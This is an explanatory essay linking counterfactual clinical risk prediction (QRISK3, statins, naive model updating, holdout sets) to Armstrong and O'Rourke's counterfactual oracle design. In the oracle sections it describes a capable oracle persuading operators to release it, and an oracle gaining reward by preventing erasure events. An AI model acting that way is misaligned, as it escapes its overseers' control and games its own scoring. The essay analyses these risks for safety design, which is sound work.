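# What counterfactual clinical risk prediction teaches about AI predictors that ignore their own influence

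## Two predictors that change what they predict

Clinical risk prediction uses a patient's recorded characteristics, such as age, blood pressure and smoking, to estimate the probability of illness within a set period. Doctors use this probability to decide whom to treat. Counterfactual risk prediction is the narrower task of estimating the probability under a course of action that the patient may not follow, usually no treatment. This is hard because the available records come from clinics that were already treating people, sometimes in response to an earlier risk score.

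Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing harm, have run into a similar difficulty. Some of them would like a powerful AI system that only answers questions, with each forecast describing what would happen if nobody read it. But people read forecasts and act on them, which changes what happens. This effect of a prediction on the outcome is its *influence*. The problem appeared first in medicine. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) traces it to a 1987 remark that prognosis "cannot be divorced from contemplated medical action". It is an open question how much of medical statisticians' work since then helps with the AI designs.

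### A heart-risk score and a pill

QRISK3 is a formula that estimates a person's chance of developing cardiovascular disease (coronary heart disease, a stroke from a blocked artery, or a mini-stroke) within ten years. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017), in *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms*, fitted it to the records of 7.89 million patients aged 25 to 84 in 981 English general practices.

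In England's health service, treatment after a high score depends largely on guidelines from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). Under the current guideline, *Cardiovascular disease* (2023), doctors should offer 20 mg of atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering statin, to people with a ten-year QRISK3 score of 10% or more. They should not rule out the drug just because the score is below 10% if the patient has an informed preference for it or there is concern that the score is too low. Both recommendations date from May 2023, and NICE's change log, *Update information* (2023), lists no revision to either up to its latest entry, in October 2025. After a high score, doctors should also discuss lifestyle changes before offering the drug, and offer a new risk assessment to patients who have tried them.

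Suppose that 100 men each have a 12% risk without a statin, and that the score predicts this exactly. In trials, statins cut risk by roughly 25%. If all 100 men take the drug, about 9 fall ill instead of 12. If half take it, 10 or 11 do. (NICE cites audit data in which about half of people scoring 10% or more are on lipid-lowering treatment.) Anyone who then compares scores with outcomes will conclude that the score was too high, even though it correctly estimated the men's risk without a statin, which is what the doctor wanted to know.

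The real QRISK3 does not quite answer that question either. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues excluded patients who were already on a statin, but kept following those who started one later. Follow-up ended only at a diagnosis of cardiovascular disease, at death, when a patient left the practice or when the data ran out. As van Geloven and colleagues point out, the resulting scores therefore describe risk under the prescribing habits of the period. A man can score low because men like him tended to start a statin a few years into follow-up. Statisticians call these later starts *treatment drop-in*. In *Treatment Drop-in*, Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021) observe that anyone who uses a score to decide whether to start treatment is assuming, knowingly or not, that it shows the risk without treatment.

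The QRISK3 data run from 1998 to the end of 2015. The first QRISK appeared in 2007 and QRISK2 in 2008, and QRISK2 went into use across the English health service. So some patients in the later years of the data very probably started statins because an older QRISK score was high. If so, the older scores helped shape the QRISK3 data.

For statins the distortion seems modest. Xu, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Accounting for Future Initiation of Statin Treatment*, studied 1,678,727 people in English general practices, about one in seven of whom began a statin during follow-up. Nobody can observe what would have happened to those patients without statins, so the researchers estimated it by assuming that the drug cut risk by 25%, as in trials, from the day each patient started it. For men aged 65 the average ten-year risk rose from 17.3% to 18.5%. For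 women aged 65 it rose from 9.91% to 10.4%. The women's average crossed NICE's threshold, but few individuals did, so the correction would have changed few treatment decisions.

Sperrin and colleagues note that Xu's group tested the model against outcomes they had adjusted by the same 25%, so the test assumes the size of the statin effect instead of checking it. *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop‐in* (2018) estimated the effect from patient records and found a similar result. Of nearly 3 million patients, 5.72% counted as later starters. A model that ignored them predicted too little risk for everyone else, while a model that allowed for them was almost exactly right.

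The gap is small because a statin reduces risk by only a quarter and most patients never started one. A more effective treatment, or one that nearly every high-risk patient receives, would make the gap much larger.

### A question-answering machine and its readers

In the AI version of the problem, the predictor is an *oracle*, an AI system whose designers have confined it to answering questions. The hope is that such a system can do little damage. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, argue that even perfect confinement would leave a problem, because the answers still affect the world. A capable enough oracle might talk its operators into releasing it, or give answers that indirectly lead to its release. They assume the worst about its abilities, reasoning that a design safe in the hardest case will be safe in easier ones. As a simpler present-day parallel, they cite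 news aggregation programs that feed readers stories reinforcing what they already think.

But an oracle can influence what it predicts without scheming. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with a toy market of 26 companies, where investors and customers respond to the oracle's profit forecasts. Once a forecast is public, a company's profit equals 70% of what it would have been without the forecast, plus 60% of the forecast. Suppose a company would have made 6 without a forecast. If the oracle publicly forecasts 6, the company makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The forecast is 1.8 too low, even though it correctly gives the profit the company would have made without it. A public forecast of 10.5 would be exactly right, since 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5.

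So "what will this company earn?" has at least three defensible answers (6, 7.8 and 10.5), and choosing between them requires saying which world the question is about. Armstrong and O'Rourke want the oracle to answer 6. Their *counterfactual oracle* is rewarded only when a random event has hidden its answer from everyone, so it has an incentive to predict what would happen if nobody read the answer.

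### The vocabulary

*Potential outcomes* are the outcomes a case would have under each available action. For example, a woman might have a stroke by 75 if she takes no statin and no stroke if she does. Only one of these outcomes is ever observed. Statisticians write Y(0) for the outcome without treatment and Y(1) for the outcome with it. The untreated risk of a patient with characteristics x is P(Y(0) = 1 | X = x). An ordinary prediction model instead estimates P(Y = 1 | X = x), where the observed outcome Y is Y(0) for the patients who went untreated and Y(1) for those who were treated.

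The notation also fits the oracle, with reading the answer in place of treatment, but less neatly. Each answer the oracle could publish is a different action, unlike a statin prescription, which is a single action. In the toy market, Y(0) is 6, but there is no single Y(1), because the profit depends on which number people read.

An *estimand* is the exact quantity a prediction is meant to estimate, including the hypothetical world it refers to. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* (Lin, Sperrin and colleagues, 2021) shows how easily two estimands can be confused. The risk of heart disease if a patient takes no statin today, whatever happens later, differs from the risk if the patient also stays off statins for a stated length of time. *Untreated risk* here means the second kind, the probability of the outcome if the patient gets no treatment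 up to the end of the prediction period. It also differs from *no-score risk*, the probability of the outcome under usual care when no risk score is shown, because many patients under usual care receive statins. "No treatment" also needs defining. Sperrin and colleagues note that a doctor who prescribes a statin may also recommend exercise, a better diet and giving up smoking, and each of these could count as an intervention.

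In machine learning, the general situation is called *performative prediction*. For example, a navigation system changes the traffic it forecasts whenever enough drivers follow its advice. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance does something instead of describing something ("I apologize"). In the formal version, introduced in 2020, a model has parameters θ, and D(θ) is the distribution of data encountered after the model is deployed. Because this distribution changes with θ, instead of staying fixed as ordinary machine learning assumes, the parameters that fitted the old data best will usually not fit the new data best.

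A *self-fulfilling* prediction makes the predicted outcome more likely. For example, a bank predicts that a customer will default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A *self-defeating* prediction makes the predicted outcome less likely, as when so many drivers take the route the system predicted would be fastest that it no longer is. Kehrenberg and colleagues also describe American school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and then spend money on helping them, because the districts want the prediction to fail. QRISK3 is used for a similar purpose. If a high score leads to a statin prescription and the statin prevents a heart attack, the score was useful even though it now looks wrong.

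A *proper scoring rule* is a way of marking forecasts under which a forecaster gets the best expected mark by reporting the true expectation. Squared error is the familiar example. Let F be the quantity in question and o the forecast. The expected squared error splits in two:

E[(F − o)²] = Var(F) + (E[F] − o)²

The first term is the spread of F, which the forecaster can't change. The second is zero when o equals E[F] and positive otherwise, so forecasting the true expectation gives the smallest error. For an event with a 10% chance of happening, the expected squared error is 0.09 for a forecast of 10% and 0.0925 for a forecast of 5%.

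All of this requires F to stay fixed while o varies, but in the toy market F changes with a public forecast. A public forecast of 6 leads to a profit of 7.8 and a squared error of 3.24, while one of 10.5 has an error of zero, so a rule that rewards accuracy scores 10.5 above the silent-world truth. Armstrong and O'Rourke rely on the same condition. They start from a general family of proper scoring rules, one of which gives the score 2Fo − o². Subtracting F² yields −(F − o)², which is squared error with a minus sign so that a higher score is better. They note that the subtraction doesn't change the best forecast, because the oracle has no influence over F². This is true in their design because scoring takes place only when nobody has seen the answer.

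### Learning about the case nobody saw

We can't observe Y(0), the outcome without the drug, for a patient who took it. Likewise, once people have read an AI's answer, we can't observe what would have happened if it had given none. Both outcomes must be estimated from other cases, and four conditions together justify doing so.

- *Consistency*: a patient who in fact goes untreated has the very outcome that "without treatment" refers to, which requires that phrase to mean one definite thing.
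- *Exchangeability*, or no confounding: among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the treated and the untreated would have fared alike if none of them had received treatment.
- *Positivity*: every kind of patient has a non-zero chance of going untreated.
- *No interference*: the treatment that one patient receives does not affect another patient's outcome.

Ten of the 13 papers that Lin and colleagues reviewed state the first three assumptions in some form, and the fourth is standard in causal inference generally. Some of these assumptions can be replaced with others. Xu and colleagues took the statin effect from trials, so they did not have to assume exchangeability and positivity in their patient records. Instead, they had to assume that the trial result holds for patients at large and, in the simple version of their method, that the drug cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion.

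In these terms, the doctor and the oracle's designer both seem to want to know what would happen without the predictor's influence, and they seem to have similar ways of finding out. The two cases correspond roughly as follows.

| In the clinic | With an oracle | Common role |
|---|---|---|
| A patient receives treatment, or a doctor sees the score | Someone reads the answer | The route by which influence reaches the outcome |
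| Holdout set: randomly chosen patients for whom nobody computes or sees a score | Erasure event: a random event that hides the answer from people while an automatic system still scores it | Chance removes the influence |
| Untreated patient | Unread answer | The case that reveals the outcome "without" |

The pairing is a hypothesis inferred from the two sets of definitions. Neither field has established it, and the following sections test it. The first row already looks strained because it pairs two clinical events with one oracle event. The clinical events can occur separately, since a doctor can see a score of 12% and prescribe nothing, or prescribe a statin without seeing a score.

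## What goes wrong when influenced outcomes are used for training or scoring

The people who run a predictor use outcomes to fit the next version (training) and to check the current one (scoring). In the statin example, a correct risk score looked too high because some of the men took the drug. If the developers trust that check and adjust the predictor, the next men with the same risk will get lower scores, and doctors will offer the drug to fewer of them.

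### Refitting a score that works

*Naive updating* means refitting a predictor on outcomes that its earlier predictions helped to change, as if they were uninfluenced. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2023), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, illustrate where it can lead with a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. To follow such patients through several updates, we need a rule for how doctors respond to the score. The simplest is that the chance of treatment equals the score, p. The share of patients who fall ill is then

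0.5(1 − p) + 0.1p = 0.5 − 0.4p

Suppose also that nobody received treatment before the score existed, so untreated risk and no-score risk are the same. Half of those early patients fell ill, so the first score of 50% is correct.

| Round | Score in use (also the share treated) | Share who fall ill (also the next score) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | 38% |
| 3 | 38% | 34.8% |
| 4 | 34.8% | 36.1% |
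| Eventually | 35.7% | 35.7% |

The score settles where p = 0.5 − 0.4p, which gives p = 0.5/1.4, or about 35.7%. Each update overshoots that value by 40% of the previous gap.

These patients' risk without treatment is still 50%. The score of 35.7% is a self-consistent prediction, meaning one that still holds after doctors have seen it and acted on it, so it matches the outcomes. But a doctor deciding whether to treat needs to know the untreated risk, and the score is 14 points below that. Out of 1,000 such patients, 300 fall ill when doctors use the original score and 357 when they use the settled one.

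The settled score does lead to fewer treatments (357 instead of 500), which might be better if the treatment is dangerous or very expensive. But nobody has weighed those drawbacks, and as Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues point out, the score settles where it does regardless of them. They give 30% as a possible settled score, which would result if doctors treated half of the patients who scored 30%.

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, had already pointed out that the better a model and its treatments work, the faster the model appears to deteriorate. In the example, the effective treatment left 30% of patients ill in the first round. A weak treatment that lowered risk only to 45% would have left 47.5% ill, and few people would have thought the score needed fixing. Lenert and colleagues concluded that refitting is not always the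 best response to an apparent decline. They recommended building the treatments into the model and monitoring its performance closely.

The bias is largest for the risk factors that prompted treatment. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues note that if a high QRISK3 score leads doctors to prescribe blood-pressure drugs, a refitted score will underestimate the danger of high blood pressure. Or suppose a score for emergency hospital admissions shows that a certain drug is risky, and doctors take their patients off it. Patients recorded as taking the drug when the score was computed then do better than if they had stayed on it, so the refitted score underestimates the drug's risk.

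### Settling down or swinging back and forth

The hospital-admissions example comes from Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, who worked out the general case. The first score, ρ₀, estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome for patients with characteristics X. Once doctors see the scores, a refit estimates something else:

E[Y | X, do(ρ₀(X))]

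Here *do* stands for computing the score and handing it out. The estimand has changed even if the data fields and fitting method are the same. If every patient gets a score, nobody can observe the original quantity any more.

Let h(p) be the risk that results among patients who are given the score p. In the example above, h(p) is 0.5 − 0.4p. Naive updating replaces each score p with h(p). Liley and colleagues assume that higher scores lead to more intervention and that intervention lowers risk, so h falls as p rises and exactly one score is self-consistent, meaning that it equals the risk that results from it. Whether updating reaches that score depends on how steeply h falls. In the example, the slope is −0.4 and the score settles. If the slope at the self-consistent score is −1 or steeper, the score ends up alternating between two values unless it started at the self-consistent one.

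A strict treatment threshold has much the same effect. Suppose a group of men have a risk of 12% without a statin and 9% with one, and doctors always prescribe at a score of 10% or more and never below it. At a score of 12%, all the men are treated, so 9% fall ill and the refitted score is 9%. At that score none are treated, so 12% fall ill and the next refit returns the score to 12%. (Liley and colleagues' theorem assumes a smooth response, so it doesn't cover a strict threshold.) Prescribing in England is looser than this. If half of the men above the threshold take the drug, 10.5% fall ill and the refitted score is 10.5%, which is still above the threshold, so the score stays there.

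Liley and colleagues also prove, with a counterexample, that better-fitting methods can produce scores that look worse. Even if each new method would beat the last on patients whom no score had influenced, the measured error can rise on the patients actually available, because each score changes the outcomes that the next one has to predict. A hospital comparing two versions might then keep the worse method.

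These theorems apply to a simplified clinic where analysts use only the latest batch of patients and see only their starting characteristics and final outcomes. Analysts who also know which patients received treatment can do better, although Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn that the intervention may be unrecorded. The damage can also be slight, as it seems to be for statins.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, take a more favourable view of settled predictions. They call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces, and they regard retraining as a natural way to reach such a model. They prove that retraining will reach one if small changes to the model have only small effects on the data and if the loss function (the penalty for errors) is smooth and curves strongly enough. A 2023 overview with the same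 main title states the condition as ε < γ/β, where ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes, γ how strongly the loss curves, and β how fast its slope can change. For squared error on a single score, γ and β are equal, so ε must be below 1. In the 50%/10% example, ε is 0.4.

The disagreement is about what the prediction is for. A stable prediction works for a bank that wants to know how many loans will default at the interest rates it charges, but not for a doctor deciding whether to treat someone, because it already includes the effect of a decision she has yet to make.

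### When doctors withhold treatment

In all of these examples, doctors treat the patients at highest risk. But when a treatment is scarce or burdensome, they sometimes reserve it for patients who are likely to do well. In small cell lung cancer, for instance, doctors use prognostic scores partly to spare patients treatment that looks futile. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model used this way can harm patients and look better as a result.

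In the main example, which is hypothetical, a hospital has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then reserves radiotherapy for patients with good predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though theirs are the tumours that respond to it.

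The example has no figures, so the ones here are invented. Half of the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 50 patients in 100 survive, compared with 40 under the new policy.

The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the usual measure of a model's *discrimination*, or how well it ranks patients. Here, it is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the invented figures, the AUC rises from 0.60 before the new policy to 0.71 after it because the patients to whom the model gave low scores have lost a treatment that was helping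 them.

In van Amsterdam and colleagues' formal setup, patients differ in one yes-or-no feature and are either treated or not. Before deployment, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only the group whose predicted probability of the outcome exceeds a threshold. The proportion of patients in each group stays the same. A model is *self-fulfilling* if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and *harmful* if some group does worse under the new policy than under the old one.

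Two results hold when the predicted outcome is a good one, such as survival. If treatment doesn't worsen survival in either group, the model is certain to be self-fulfilling. The model is harmful exactly when the new policy withdraws treatment from a group it was helping or extends treatment to a group it hurts. So if everyone used to get a treatment that helps both groups, withdrawing it from those with a poor prognosis is certain to do harm, and the AUC is certain not to fall. Neither condition depends on how well the model fitted past data, so a good validation study offers no protection.

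Conversely, a model that helps patients can score worse after it is put into use. Suppose half of a group of untreated men have a 20% risk of a heart attack and the other half have a 10% risk. A model identifies the high-risk men, and a drug cuts their risk to 12%. Heart attacks fall from 15 per 100 men to 11, but the AUC falls from 0.60 to 0.53 because the two groups' risks are now closer together. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it. The table gives van Amsterdam and colleagues' conclusions for each combination of circumstances.

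| Policy with the model | Policy before | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat those likely to survive | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Treat those likely to survive | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat those at high risk of illness | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat those at high risk of illness | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues intend this table for checking whether a model already deployed without proper testing did harm. They don't recommend using it to vet new models. In simulations, they found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1, without assuming extreme treatment effects. They used no patient data, so how often this happens in hospitals is unknown. They also point out that guidance from American and European medicines regulators on monitoring AI software concentrates on predictive performance.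 To find out whether a model helps, they would rather give it to a randomly chosen group of doctors and compare their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose doctors don't have it.

Repeated refitting makes the self-fulfilling case worse. In the example of fast-growing tumours, 40% of patients survive with radiotherapy and 20% without it. If the chance of treatment equals the predicted chance of survival, refitting lowers the prediction from 40% to 28%, then to 25.6%, and it settles at 25%. If doctors instead treat only patients whose predicted survival is above 30%, a prediction of either 40% or 20% will match the outcome, because it determines whether patients get radiotherapy. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar danger with ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. If a model's forecasts lead doctors to withhold ECMO from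 stem-cell transplant patients, their survival may get worse, and nobody will notice if the technology improves enough to save them.

### Calibrated before and after

Discrimination measures only how well a model ranks patients. A model is *calibrated* if its scores are right on average, so that 30% of the patients with a score of 30% have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that in their setup, a model can be calibrated on past records and stay calibrated once doctors use it only if, for each group, either the treatment policy has not changed or the treatment makes no difference to the outcome. They conclude that a model that stays calibrated in this way is useless for treatment decisions.

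The reason is a short piece of algebra. For each group of patients,

change in risk = (change in the share treated) × (effect of treatment on risk)

If the model was correct before deployment and is still correct afterwards, the risk has not changed. The left side is therefore zero, and so is one of the factors on the right.

The proof in van Amsterdam and colleagues' 2023 preprint assumes that the model fits the historical data perfectly, so each group's score equals its observed rate. It also requires a single yes-or-no feature, an unchanged mix of the two groups, and a new policy that treats only one of them. The notation implicitly assumes that each group's risks with and without treatment stay the same over time.

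That last assumption matters a great deal in practice. Suppose 12% of a group of untreated men used to fall ill. Their untreated risk has since risen to 16% for unrelated reasons, but they all now take a statin that cuts it by a quarter, so 12% still fall ill. The score is calibrated at both dates, even though the drug now prevents 4 cases in every 100 men.

When a model uses more than one feature, patients of different kinds can share a score. If treatment helps some of them and harms others to the same extent, the model stays calibrated even though individual patients gain or lose. The total number of cases still can't change if the mix of scores stays the same. "Useless" also refers only to the predicted outcome. A model that led doctors to stop an ineffective treatment would stay calibrated and spare patients the side effects.

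The 35.7% score is consistent with the theorem because it is calibrated once doctors use it, but not on the original records, in which half of the patients fell ill.

### The same errors with an oracle

The medical papers do not discuss oracles, so this is an inference from the shared arithmetic. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's toy market, a public forecast of 6 led to a profit of 7.8. Suppose the designers retrain the oracle each year on the profit that followed its last forecast. Its next forecast is 7.8, which leads to a profit of 8.88. A forecast of 8.88 then leads to a profit of 9.53, and both forecast and profit keep rising towards 10.5. The oracle's error shrinks every year (1.8, then 1.08, then 0.65) while its forecasts move further from the 6 the designers wanted.

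Choosing between predictors by their past accuracy can have the same effect without any retraining. Perdomo and colleagues give an example, a biased coin, in which the most accurate forecast isn't self-consistent, meaning it doesn't match the chance that results from publishing it. In one version, an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a public forecast raises that chance by a tenth of the forecast's excess over 50%. A forecast of 70% makes the chance 72%, and the self-consistent forecast is about 72.2%. But the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 75%, although the event then happens only 72.5% of the time. The higher forecast exaggerates the chance, but it also pushes the event closer to certainty, which makes the event easier to predict and reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. The difference is tiny here (0.200 against 0.202 for a forecast of 70%), but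 it favours the forecast with more influence. The example doesn't require the forecaster to want influence, and whether an AI system might seek it is a separate question.

Sometimes we can't tell whether a prediction that came true would have come true without its influence. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe models whose predictions of a high chance of death lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. If a patient then dies, doctors can't tell from the death whether treatment would have worked. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* counts such a prediction as self-fulfilling even when the patient would have died anyway, because the prediction changed how the death came about and prevented doctors from learning from it. The same problem arises if an oracle forecasts that a company will fail and lenders who read the forecast call in their loans.

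A correct forecast of the uninfluenced world can also score badly. Suppose an oracle correctly gives a dam an 80% chance of failing within a year if nobody repairs it. Engineers read the forecast and repair the dam, which holds. Scored against that outcome, the oracle has a squared error of 0.64. A rival that put the risk at 5% has an error of 0.0025, but if the engineers had relied on the rival's forecast, the dam would probably have failed. Influence doesn't excuse every miss, though, since a forecast may have been wrong. Van Amsterdam and colleagues similarly note that when a clinical model's performance drops, the model may be preventing bad outcomes, or it may never have worked well on the new patients.

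So the warning about past accuracy carries over, but the details of the clinical analysis do so less well. Liley and colleagues could prove that only one score is self-consistent because they assumed that doctors respond to a higher score by lowering the risk. People who read an oracle's answer may make the predicted outcome more or less likely, so there may be several self-consistent answers or none. A clinic also sees thousands of similar patients, which allows a refit to settle on a figure for them. An oracle may get a particular question only once. Retraining would then change how it answers questions in general, and we can't predict the result with the arithmetic above.

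The calibration theorem needs the most care when applied to AI predictors. Its algebra still applies if we replace treatment with reading the answer, at least where readers can react in only one way. But its conclusion that a doubly calibrated model is useless assumes that the doctor wants to change the outcome. People find weather forecasts useful without changing the weather. Similarly, an oracle that was equally well calibrated on read and unread answers might be very useful for planning. Its designers would be pleased, because this would suggest that its answers had little net effect on the outcomes, whereas a doctor would be disappointed to infer the same about a risk score.

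One proposed remedy is to give influenced outcomes less weight in training, as *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests for AI systems that learn from decisions to stop treatment. In the 50%/10% example, if half of the total weight goes to uninfluenced patients, of whom 50% fall ill, the score settles at about 41.7% instead of 35.7%. It reaches 50% only if influenced outcomes get no weight. All the training outcomes must then come from patients whom the score did not affect, which is why Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose withholding the score from some patients at random.

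## Hiding predictions at random: holdout sets and erasure events

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle and the holdout sets of Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues both work by withholding some predictions at random and training the predictor only on the outcomes in those cases. The drawback is that somebody has to go without a prediction.

### How the counterfactual oracle works

Suppose an oracle's designers want to know some quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months' time. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, the question goes through these steps:

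1. The designers define F exactly enough for a machine to look up its value later, and put the question to the oracle.
2. The oracle produces an answer, o, which nobody sees yet.
3. A random event, E, either happens or doesn't. This is the erasure event, and its probability is small.
4. If E doesn't happen, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only afterwards do people read the answer.
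5. If E happens, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the value of F and gives the oracle the reward S(F, o), where S is a proper scoring rule.

Let I_E be 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. One formula then covers both branches:

R = I_E × S(F, o)

The oracle has to answer before it can know whether E will happen, so the best it can do is maximize the expected reward. (Below, E on its own is the erasure event, while E[…] with square brackets is an expected value.)

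E[I_E × S(F, o)] = P(E) × E[S(F, o) | E]

P(E) is a fixed number, so it changes the size of the reward but not which answer earns the most. If the score is squared error with a minus sign, the other factor is

E[S(F, o) | E] = −Var(F | E) − (E[F | E] − o)²

This is the usual split of squared error, restricted to unread answers. It failed for public forecasts because F changed with the forecast. Here nobody reads o, so neither the mean nor the spread of F depends on it, and E[F | E, o] = E[F | E] for every possible answer. The oracle therefore earns the most by answering E[F | E], the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer.

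The company makes 6 if nobody reads a forecast. If one answer in ten is erased and the automatic system scores only those answers, an answer of 6 has zero loss. An answer of 10.5 would come true if people read it, but the oracle gets no reward for that. When that answer is erased, its squared error is 20.25, so its expected loss is about 2. If the designers also scored the answers that people read, the best answer would be about 8.7, which is wrong whether or not people read it.

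The zero reward also protects against an answer that would lead people to release the oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke assume exists. The oracle's reward is already settled at zero by the time anyone could read such an answer, so it gains nothing by giving it. This argument requires an automatic scorer that the oracle can't manipulate and a lottery that it can't influence. Under squared error, the score on an erasure is never above zero, so an oracle that could prevent erasures would increase its expected reward by doing so.

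The design limits what people can ask. Suppose doctors ask whether a new treatment will work, intending to try it only if the answer is encouraging. If the answer is erased, they don't try the treatment, so the automatic system has nothing to score. Armstrong and O'Rourke conclude that the answer is informative only if the doctors test the treatment whenever an erasure occurs. They also rule out putting an erased question to a second oracle, because people would read the second answer and it would influence the outcome. Several different questions can share one lottery, however, with their scores added together.

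### The experiment with 26 companies

To test the idea, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network (one hidden layer of 128 units) on their toy market of 26 companies. The network's only input was which company the question concerned, and it learned only from erased forecasts. If nobody reads the forecast, company number i makes a profit of 26 − i, so these profits run from 25 down to 0.

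Company 20, the earlier example, makes a profit of 6 if nobody reads a forecast and 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. Its self-consistent forecast is 10.5. For every company in this market, the self-consistent forecast is 1.75 times the profit it would make if nobody read a forecast.

During training, the mean squared error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones. Under the market's rule, a company with unread profit u makes 0.7u + 0.6u = 1.3u once people have read a forecast of u, so the published forecast ends up too low by 0.3u. The squared error then averages about 19 over the 26 companies. The error is largest for company 1, which has a forecast of 25 and a profit of 32.5. Anyone who judged this oracle by its published forecasts would think it had failed to learn the market, even though it had learned to predict unread profits, as its designers wanted.

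The experiment confirms the arithmetic but little else. The network could not manipulate anyone, and the companies responded to forecasts by a fixed rule, so we can't infer from it how a very capable oracle would behave.

### Holding patients out

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe the clinic with two functions. The first, f, gives the probability that a patient with characteristics x falls ill when doctors aren't using a risk score, and the second, g, gives that probability when they are. Both functions can change over time. They aim to estimate f, the risk without a score, which is different from the risk without treatment.

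Once every patient has a score, analysts can observe only g, and g does not determine f. Suppose 9% of a group fall ill while a score is in use. Their no-score risk might be 12%, with the score preventing a quarter of the cases, or 10%, with the score preventing a tenth. Treatment records would help narrow this down, but Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell from a record how much the score influenced a doctor's decision.

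Analysts divide time into periods. Late in each period, a random sample of patients goes without a score, and their doctors treat them according to best practice. The analysts fit the next score to these patients alone, and doctors use it during the following period. Patients who had a score but no treatment can't replace the random sample, because their doctors usually had reasons for not treating them.

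Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues compare four strategies:

- *Holdout*: refit each new score on the randomly held-out patients.
- *No update*: keep using the original score.
- *Naive update*: refit on patients whose doctors saw the old score.
- *Alternative*: use any other method whose average error stays above some fixed amount, however many patients there are.

A strategy's excess illnesses are those beyond the number that would occur in a clinic whose doctors know f exactly. Let N be the number of patients per unit of time. For large N, the total excess under the holdout strategy can be kept to the order of N^(2/3), while the excess under each of the other three strategies grows at least in proportion to N. If the population becomes eight times larger, the excess grows about fourfold under the holdout strategy and at least eightfold under the others.

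The exponent comes from balancing three losses. Suppose analysts hold out about N^(1/3) patients for each update and make about N^(1/3) updates per unit of time.

- The number of held-out patients is N^(1/3) × N^(1/3) = N^(2/3), and each adds a fixed cost.
- A score fitted to n patients has a mean squared error of order 1/n, here N^(−1/3). Spread over N patients, that also costs N^(2/3).
- The true risk drifts between updates. The bound on this cost is proportional to the gap between updates, which is N^(−1/3), so for N patients it is again N^(2/3).

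A larger holdout would raise the first cost, and a smaller one would raise the second.

The proof assumes that the true risk drifts enough to matter but without sudden jumps, that the error shrinks as 1/n, and that the cost per patient is proportional to the score's mean squared error. It also assumes that patients are independent of one another and arrive at a steady rate. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues show that some of these assumptions can be loosened. For instance, if the model has the wrong form, so that its error never shrinks to zero, the holdout cost also grows in proportion to N, though they expect it to stay below the others.

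The N^(2/3) result needs updates to become more frequent as the population grows. With a fixed gap between updates, such as five years, drift adds a cost proportional to N under the holdout strategy too. As N grows, the holdout strategy's cost still approaches that of an idealized clinic that can observe no-score outcomes without withholding anyone's score, while the costs of the other strategies remain higher.

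The result for the fourth strategy also partly assumes its conclusion, because it covers only methods that never get f right. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that practically every method without a holdout fails in this way. They accept that analysts with much fuller records, or with a risk that doesn't drift, might do better without one. But their argument is persuasive for a clinic with ordinary records. In their simulation, the cost per patient rose steadily without updates and sharply with naive updates. With holdouts it stayed low, apart from a brief spike each time some patients went without a score.

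### How many patients to hold out

If the holdout set is too small, the new score is inaccurate for everyone. If it is too large, many patients miss out on a good score. With n patients held out of a total of N, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost as

n × k₁ + (N − n) × k₂(n)

Here k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score comes from n held-out patients. They assume that k₂ falls as n grows, with diminishing returns, and eventually drops below k₁, and that k₁ doesn't depend on n. There is then a single best holdout size, at which holding out one more patient would harm that patient as much as it helped all the others combined.

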